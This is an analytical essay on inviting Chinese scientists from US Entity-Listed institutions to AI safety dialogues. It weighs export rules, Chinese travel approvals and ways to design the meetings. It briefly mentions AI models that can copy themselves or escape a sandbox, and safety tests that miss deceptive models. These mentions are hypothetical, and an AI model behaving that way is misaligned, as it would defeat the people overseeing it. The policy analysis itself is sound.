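Some printed affiliations are too general to test. One contributor to the 2025 Singapore report appears only under "Chinese Academy of Sciences". BIS has put some of the academy's more than 100 institutes on the Entity List, including the Institute of Computing Technology, but not the academy as a whole. The 2026 report gives Andrew Yao's affiliation only as the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, while IDAIS also prints his posts at Tsinghua. The table therefore counts him at the Shanghai meeting but not in Singapore ten months later.

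Excluding people with military ties would also rule out many of the Americans, and a Chinese host who did so could not hold a serious meeting with American AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An Anthropic researcher and an adviser to xAI signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that month. The first Singapore report lists staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one from RAND, a research organisation that has worked for the US Air Force since the 1940s.

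### Dialogues that don't publish names

The best-known unofficial dialogue on military AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. They have met since 2019 to discuss AI and national security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who leads the Tsinghua centre, wrote a public article about the talks in 2020 with John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings. The two organisations don't seem to publish complete lists of participants, so outsiders can't count how many came from listed institutions.

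Military links are probably a reason to invite someone to a dialogue on keeping AI out of nuclear command, because the experts there will want to hear from people who know how their armed forces work.

But a dialogue can keep its discussions private and still name its participants. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes the October 2025 talks in Beijing as off the record and lists the members of both delegations.

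### What organisers did after the listings

Neither the Safe AI Forum nor the Singapore government appears to have announced a policy on guests from listed institutions, and the published record contains only hints of one.

The Singapore meeting took place on 26 April 2025, a month after BIS listed BAAI. Its report names Juntao Dai as a contributor from BAAI, without comment. HongJiang Zhang had signed as BAAI's founding chairman in Venice seven months earlier, but the Singapore report lists him as co-founder and chairman of WIZ.AI and chief adviser to the One North Foundation. He probably gave his current jobs because he had left BAAI. Neither he nor the organisers seem to have been hiding a link to the institute, since the report prints its name next to Dai's.

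Nobody from BAAI attended the May 2026 meeting, but the report lists Xiao Yajun of Huawei, which had been on the Entity List for seven years. The organisers therefore can't have had a rule against everyone from institutions on that list. The 2026 meeting also had contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance and Ant Group, whereas none of China's large technology companies appears in the 2025 report, so Chinese industry became more visible in the Singapore process after the listings. Both reports state that contributors' views are "in their individual capacities", and both name their employers.

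American companies also took part in the 2026 meeting, so the export rules applied to what they told the guest from Huawei. Most of the report surveys research priorities, which involves little unpublished technology. The companion report needed more care because it describes how developers manage the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and draws on what companies said about their own practices. An engineer could easily reveal more in conversation than her company had in writing.

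By contrast, the statement from the July 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, the first since the listings, has no signatory from BAAI or Zhipu. The Safe AI Forum's Chinese partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute.

The change of partner means little, because the series has a new one almost every time. It worked with the Berggruen Institute in Venice, and a meeting in Shanghai would be expected to have hosts from Shanghai. The missing names are slightly better evidence. Eleven people from China signed in Venice, not counting a doctoral student in Zurich, and five of them signed again in Shanghai. All three signatories from BAAI and Zhipu were among the six who did not. If six people had dropped out at random, all three would have been among them roughly one time in ten. This is suggestive, but people also miss meetings because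 of illness, travel or a change of topic.

The Safe AI Forum has more reason to be careful than the Singapore government. It came out of an American non-profit, so US law applies to it directly, and its donors may be nervous. A Singaporean ministry can invite anyone it likes and leave the American companies to handle their own compliance.

Signing a statement online is easier than going to a meeting, since it involves no travel or technical conversation. Tang Jie is among the initial signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 petition asking governments to agree on limits. Its list of individual signatories describes him as the founder of Z.ai, the name Zhipu now uses abroad, and doesn't mention Tsinghua. He could have signed as a professor but instead used his affiliation with Zhipu, which was on the Entity List.

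The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised the fifth IDAIS meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a Tsinghua University news item, names the four founders among the participants. Two of them, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua. The head of the Safe AI Forum also led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI in March, so the university remains the series' main link to China.

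The London statement concerns AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. This topic is convenient for scientists whose employers or governments do military work, because they don't have to discuss what their own armed forces are building. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions define "non-state actors" differently. The English version includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that can and want to misuse AI. The Chinese version defines them as actors whom no government has authorised. A private company that hacks on a government contract could therefore fit the English definition but not the Chinese one.

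### China's AI safety association

Official contact has the same problem. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes since 2023, and China presented its equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in Paris in February 2025. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions with no visible staff or budget of its own. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China in international conversations. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its website is only in English.

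BAAI belongs to it. Six weeks after China had offered the world this contact point, the US government restricted one of its members.

The Entity List does not cover CnAISDA, because the entry names BAAI and the association isn't one of BAAI's branches. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule would probably not change this, because a network of institutions has no obvious owner. An American can deal with a Tsinghua professor who speaks for CnAISDA under the same rules as before. But BAAI's licence requirement still applies to BAAI employees when they speak for CnAISDA.

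The lists track military ties poorly. Another member of the association, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and advises the government on industrial policy. One arm of CCID serves the military industry and says it offers testing services and helps bring products of "military-civilian innovation" to market. CCID has little history in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues call it the association's most surprising participant. They mention no listing of CCID. A host who checks only the Entity List would therefore flag BAAI, which denies doing military work, but might overlook the military work that CCID advertises. A CCID researcher could also have more trouble getting an exchange visa under Proclamation 10043 than a host would expect from the list.

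CnAISDA's natural American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The Center and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so a proposal for joint tests would come from the department that accused a CnAISDA member of building models for defence.

The listing would hinder joint testing most. Singer and colleagues identify BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as the members that have done substantial work on evaluating models, although they add that its quality is sometimes unclear. An American company could compare published test results with all three, but it would need a licence to give BAAI unpublished test questions or details of how its own model failed them. The other two could still take part if they are not on the Entity List themselves, but everyone would have to keep the restricted material from their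 BAAI colleagues, which is awkward in a network meant to present a common position.

Governments outside the United States are freer to engage with listed institutions. Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has already worked with BAAI, though any American technology those governments pass on remains subject to the EAR.

The question has become more pressing since May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI. Xiao Qian welcomed the decision in Foreign Policy, noting that the two governments had held no such talks since May 2024. She is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that meets with Brookings and deputy head of the Tsinghua institute that co-hosted CnAISDA's launch. Few Chinese experts work on this, and the same people are likely to join unofficial dialogues, take part in CnAISDA and advise the official delegation.

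## Can an AI safety dialogue credibly invite such scientists as individuals?

The Boston organiser may lawfully invite the Beihang professor "in a personal capacity". Her funders, the participating American companies and perhaps a congressional committee will still ask whether the phrase means anything. She has a good answer if the invitation passes four tests.

- The legal test: she can defend the invitation in law, session by session.
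- The independence test: the guest can depart from his employer's line without serious harm to himself.
- The standing test: his institution gains no standing from the visit that it would otherwise lack.
- The take-home test: he takes home nothing that should not travel.

The organiser has most control over the legal and take-home tests, because she decides what her speakers explain in front of the invited scientist. His independence depends on his employer and his government, and the standing test depends partly on how his university later uses the visit. When IDAIS met in London in April 2026, Tsinghua University put "Tsinghua experts" ahead of "global AI leaders" in its headline, although it wasn't one of the hosts. BAAI cited its part in such dialogues when it protested its listing.

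### Who decides whether he can come

Chinese academics have to apply for approval, called *shenpi*, for activities with foreign partners. Eric Siyi Zhang (2022), in *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges*, explains that in 2019 the education ministry let 75 leading universities approve some foreign travel, but not attendance at conferences. A ministry rule limits a work trip to one country to five days, which is enough for a two-day workshop but not for a week of side visits. Zhang attributes such limits to Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption and waste rather than to a wish to isolate scientists.

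Joining by video doesn't avoid the procedure. In 2020 Peking University told its staff and students to treat an online conference with a foreign host like a trip abroad, according to a translation by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC). Applicants had to submit the agenda, a list of all organisers and participants, and an explanation of their own role 15 days ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *China cracks down on foreign-hosted online conferences*. Times Higher Education's *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020) reports that scholars in mainland China described this as no major shift. An organiser can't promise guests a confidential participant list if one of them has to file it with his university.

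In February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them as a bargaining chip (carried in Taipei Times, 2025). Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere issued warnings, not a formal ban, according to GZERO Media (2025). People who travelled anyway had to report their contacts in detail on their return, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

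By May 2026, some of these scientists needed permission to travel. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times, describes a requirement that people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek get approval first. Officials decide whom to restrict based on importance to the country as well as rank and employer. In September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now need approval too, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). Prominent university researchers have faced such restrictions for years. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to either.

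State Council Order 841 took effect on 15 September 2026. It lets the authorities bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country for breaking export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The authorities need not warn them, according to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*. *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026) summarises a separate clause, under which anyone whose illegal acts abroad harm national security or interests may have to stay in China for six months to three years after returning. HRIC (2026) points out that embassies and provincial governments can judge the person's conduct.

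China's immigration agency replied that the new rules would not disrupt normal travel. A police university professor added that academic exchanges were not a target, because a person must both break a rule and endanger security before officials can act (Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026)). But those two conditions belong to the technology clause and don't settle how officials will read the clause on conduct abroad. The Japanese firm TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology clause by 6 November. Vague rules can still make people careful, and USCET, an American non-profit that promotes educational exchange with China, argues that ambiguity shapes scholars' behaviour as much as formal limits do.

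Chinese scientists travel abroad more than the rules suggest. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had banned public employees' work trips for "ordinary research, exchange and study" (Deccan Herald's *No passports, no study abroad*). Yet Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were in London in person the following April, and the Singapore meeting in May had contributors from Alibaba. The authorities seem to select who goes rather than stop everyone, which does little to reassure a host who meets only the people they allow to travel.

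### How far Chinese scientists disagree in public

Permission to travel would matter less if Chinese scientists spoke freely once they arrived. Some have taken positions that their government has not. In October 2025 Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human intelligence (Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*). Beijing has not endorsed a halt. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an earlier call to pause large AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI, a Californian non-profit that wants to stop superintelligence, has an interest in finding such voices in China, but the scientists did sign these statements. Both Yao and Zeng also have roles in CnAISDA,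 China's AI safety association.

Other Chinese experts say the opposite. In December 2026 Gao Wen, a state adviser who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and worries about AI should not hold it back, according to the Russian news agency TASS. He would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or exceed the limits their designers set. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, according to the Russian site 72news. If a host invited both Yao and Gao, the dialogue would include their disagreement.

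Fang Shimin, a Chinese science writer, claimed in October 2026 that the American debate about whether AI is dangerous would neither arise nor be permitted in China. This is not literally true, since the state-run Global Times reported a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026). But Fang is probably closer to the truth about the mood. He describes a Tsinghua event where a vice-dean from Peking University promised that China would beat the United States in AI within three to five years.

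None of these scientists criticised Chinese military AI or their own employer, which should worry a host. Chinese leaders may find a halt to superintelligence convenient because American companies lead the field, so a scientist who asks for one takes less risk than it seems. Yao is also China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, so a 30-year-old at the same university can't count on the same tolerance.

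In 2021 Jia Qingguo, an international relations professor at Peking University, submitted a proposal to China's top political advisory body arguing that the management of contacts with foreigners had gone "beyond a reasonable limit". He said some institutes required a detailed report after each meeting and forbade scholars to see the same foreigner more than twice a year. He proposed requiring approval only for the few people with access to confidential information (South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’*). Jia criticized his government's rules under his own name, but he did so through an official channel and presented his criticism as advice on how to serve the state better.

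Jia's examples may not fit the Beihang professor. Zhang notes that Jia was probably describing his own discipline, and that natural scientists meet much less political interference. Universities worry more that natural scientists will leak classified work. But a computer scientist at an AI safety dialogue would be speaking about policy. He may be used to discussing training methods with foreigners, but not what his government should do.

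Western laboratory employees are freer to speak, as the three at Anthropic showed, but they aren't free of their employers either. The 2024 right-to-warn letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, and an engineer who contradicts her company at a workshop may lose her job. She and the professor could both spend a session reciting prepared positions. The organiser should therefore ask whether each guest has ever publicly said something that the employer would not have said.

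### Three views of separation

Some scientific bodies hold that people should be able to take part in science wherever they work. In 2022, after learning that some scholars in China had been unable to attend its annual conference, the Association for Asian Studies, an American society, said that it "firmly supports the right of scholars worldwide" to exchange ideas and research (Michigan Public (2022)). Stanford University's *Track 2 Diplomacy Effort on U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange Publishes Final Report* describes 27 essays in support of scholarly ties that the Washington think tank CSIS and Peking University gathered. The best argument for this view is that a scientific claim is true or false whoever makes it. If a researcher at a listed institute finds that a popular safety test misses deceptive models, laboratories everywhere need to know, and she can tell them only if someone lets her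 speak.

Chinese societies use similar language but ask for something else. Sixteen of them jointly opposed "academic barriers" in 2026, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. During the NeurIPS dispute, the China Computer Federation demanded equal rights "to all institutions", as SoylentNews (2026) reports. The federation wanted NeurIPS to include scientists' employers again, not just the scientists as individuals. If a host offers a personal invitation as a compromise, the guest's colleagues may therefore consider it an insult.

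Sceptics in Congress and in research security think that no such separation exists in China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, introduced the SAFE Research Act, which would have counted joint papers against American researchers even if the papers grew out of private friendships. Sceptics can point to military-civil fusion and to a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. Hope (2025) adds in *Talent Policies Drive Tech Race While Party Courts Sinologists* that the party has for decades treated highly intelligent people as a strategic resource of the state. On this view the guest's sincerity doesn't matter, because once he is home the state can ask him what he learned.

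The travel lists support the sceptics, since officials pick people for their importance to the country. But the sceptics' argument is strongest when the host relies on promises of confidentiality. If she tells the professor nothing that she would not publish, it makes little difference who questions him afterwards. The sceptics' concern still applies to judgement and technique. Li, an analyst at Singapore's RSIS, calls this the "tacit layer" of knowledge, which moves between countries with people (ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026)). An experienced engineer can tell a colleague which approaches are a waste of time without revealing any files, and no agenda will prevent every such remark.

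Practitioners of unofficial diplomacy often see a guest's connections as the reason to invite him. A dialogue with someone nobody in Beijing listens to won't change what Beijing does. Jia argued that experts who keep in touch with foreigners give their government better advice, which assumes that the government hears from them. Pugwash values its meetings for the same reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that CnAISDA's leading figures, including Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, already had strong ties to the government.

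Sceptics and practitioners both expect an invited scientist to report on the dialogue after returning home. Sceptics worry that the report will include technical methods, while practitioners hope it will pass on the arguments they made. A host can satisfy both groups only if she keeps techniques out of the discussion, and she is more likely to succeed at that than at controlling whom the scientist talks to.

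### The more private the guest, the smaller his influence

A Chinese researcher who has left his university, holds no advisory post and pays his own fare can say what he likes, and no institution gains anything from his visit. But if the Americans convince him that companies should report serious AI accidents within two days, he has nobody to tell. Hu Side fails the independence test badly because he reported to Zhu Guangya every night during the 1988 nuclear talks, but that is how his superior heard what the Americans had said.

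China's travel controls make the choice harder. Officials restrict people by importance, so the scientists a dialogue most wants to meet are probably much the same people who need permission to travel. An influential guest has usually come with the state's consent, and a guest who didn't need it may not have much influence.

Reputation partly solves this problem. Yao's influence comes from his prize and long career as well as his official positions, so he can sign a statement as an individual and still expect officials to read it. HongJiang Zhang, BAAI's founding chairman, is now a partner at an investment firm. In September 2026 he said that developers should put more effort into testing models and less into expanding their capabilities (Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026)). A former leader like him no longer speaks for the institute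 but presumably still knows the people who run it. Few people are in such positions, and the dialogues already invite them.

Keeping names confidential can help with everyone else. Pugwash's practice lets guests report what was said, but not who said it. The professor could float an idea in Boston and then tell his dean that "someone" had proposed it. This works only if he isn't the sole guest from China, because otherwise the dean will know who proposed it. The organiser should therefore invite several Chinese guests from different institutions. According to Jia's proposal, some Chinese institutions require at least two of their own people at any meeting with foreigners, so an organiser who refuses a companion can lose the guest. But two colleagues from one university may report on each other.

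### Three people she might invite

Suppose the organiser wants someone from an AI institute in Beijing that is on the Entity List but not the SDN list. She could ask the director, a junior researcher, or a university professor who works there one day a week.

The organiser can lawfully invite the director, who has the most influence of the three. But few people would believe that he came as an individual, because he sets the official line he is supposed to depart from. His institute can also use a photograph of him beside a famous American to argue that the listing was a mistake. The organiser would do better to drop the phrase "personal capacity" and defend his presence as a policy conversation with the head of a listed institute. If her funders can't accept that, she shouldn't invite him under another label.

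The junior researcher passes the standing test, since hardly anyone would say that her visit honours the institute. She does worst on the take-home test, because she writes code every week and could use a new method as soon as she returns. Her junior rank doesn't lower the legal risk, since the licence requirement also covers her. She also has the least freedom to disagree, because her director may decide on her promotion and may have chosen her for the trip. She is a good guest for a session on published papers, where she can defend her own results, but a poor choice for a debate on what China should do.

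A part-time professor at the institute has another salary and a reputation outside it, so he is freer to contradict it, and he probably knows its director well enough to pass on what he heard. His legal position is less clear. Working there one day a week may make him an employee, depending on his contract, and the organiser should treat him as one unless he can show otherwise. She should print both posts on his badge, because if she prints only his university and a journalist later finds the institute's name on his web page, the omission will look deliberate.

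The part-time professor is the best choice for a dialogue that has to be both private and useful. The director is a better guest if the organiser wants a decision, and the junior researcher is better if she wants to know how an experiment worked. The professor's advantage would disappear if his university paid him only a nominal salary and the institute funded his laboratory, so the organiser should ask who funds his work.

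### How the design of the meeting can help

The organiser can also keep the guest list and change the meeting. The table shows how six common arrangements affect each test for a guest from an institution on the Entity List.

| Design | Legal | Independence | Standing | Take-home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published agenda and papers | Helps | Hurts, if employers clear the papers | Little effect | Helps |
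| Open technical sessions, closed policy sessions | Helps | Helps in the closed sessions | Little effect | Helps |
| Host in a third country | Little effect | Helps a little | Little effect | No effect |
| Independent funding | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps | No effect |
| Affiliation disclosed | Helps | No effect | Hurts a little | Helps |
| Advance advice from regulators | Helps most | No effect | No effect | Helps with US-controlled technology |

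If speakers post their papers before the meeting, the organiser can show that the professor heard only what anyone could read. Publishing the agenda gives up little secrecy, because the professor may have to submit it to his university anyway. But a position paper on policy that the university has had to approve will probably contain the university's position, and the professor will then find it hard to say anything else in the discussion. The organiser should ask for papers on technical work only and let participants discuss policy without preparing papers.

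The EAR favour open technical sessions, so a dialogue can keep those open and close only its policy sessions. Many organisers do the reverse because technical talks seem more sensitive. In the closed policy sessions, guests can try out an idea about government policy without the press reporting it. This design leaves no place for safety information that is too dangerous to publish, which the organiser can only leave out or apply for a licence to share.

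The professor's own talk can also cause trouble under China's export controls. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that in October 2026 China proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of AI that is highly capable of copying itself or escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment), unless it is already public. Safety researchers especially want to discuss these dangers. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must already register some transfers, such as licences and sales of ownership. A conference talk is not obviously one of these, but the commerce ministry can add to the list. A later Hindustan Times article, *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, describes the export bans as already law. The professor should find out which rules are in force before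 he speaks, since a breach could now prevent his next trip abroad.

**If the host is in a third country**, for example in London or Singapore, Chinese guests don't need a US visa or have to visit the United States, which the 2025 warnings singled out. The meeting also looks less like an American project. But China's travel approval rules and US controls on American technology apply wherever the meeting takes place. Singapore may not look neutral to Chinese officials either. After Manus, an AI start-up that had moved there from China, agreed to be sold to Meta, Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale and temporarily barred the founders from leaving China. An engineer from a Chinese start-up who asks to visit Singapore might have to persuade his government that he intends to come back.

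The move also creates paperwork. Beihang University's published procedure for one of its institutes, mainly for student trips, requires an invitation letter that names the traveller and comes from the destination country. If the professor's department has a similar rule, the Boston organiser will need a partner in Singapore to issue the letter. Under Order 841, whoever issues the letter is responsible for its truthfulness. A partner who calls a policy dialogue a "technical seminar" to get it approved could put the guest at risk.

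**Independent funding.** A foundation with no stake in the outcome can pay for everyone's travel. Beihang then can't use funding to influence what the professor says or claim to have sponsored the event, and no company can pay for a seat. Outside funding may also remove one Chinese objection, since officials introduced many of the travel limits to save public funds, but the professor would still need approval. American foundations may hesitate to pay for a guest from a listed institution, and one that agrees may ask for a say in the guest list.

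Speakers need to know an invited scientist's affiliation to protect their unpublished work. Disclosing it also takes away critics' best evidence. In 2018 Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute showed that some Chinese military scientists had gone abroad under affiliations that hid their employers, for example by naming a civilian-sounding institute in Zhengzhou instead of an army university. Since then, omitting an affiliation has looked worse than printing an awkward one. Printing the institution's name gives it some publicity. The organiser can limit this by leaving out its logo, not thanking it in the report and telling the guest that the institution may not announce itself as a partner, but she can't stop its press office from writing a story.

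**Advance advice from regulators.** A written answer from BIS that covers the actual programme would protect the organiser better than anything else here. She should describe the sessions precisely, because an answer to a vague question won't protect her if the talks turn out differently. The answer may come too late or be wrong. OFAC reversed its advice on the Beirut speakers only after a lawsuit, long after the planned event. If BIS cautiously answered "no" in writing, she would be worse off than if she had relied on a sound legal opinion of her own. BIS can advise only on American law. Only the professor can ask what Chinese law allows him to say, and if he asks, his employer will probably hear about it.
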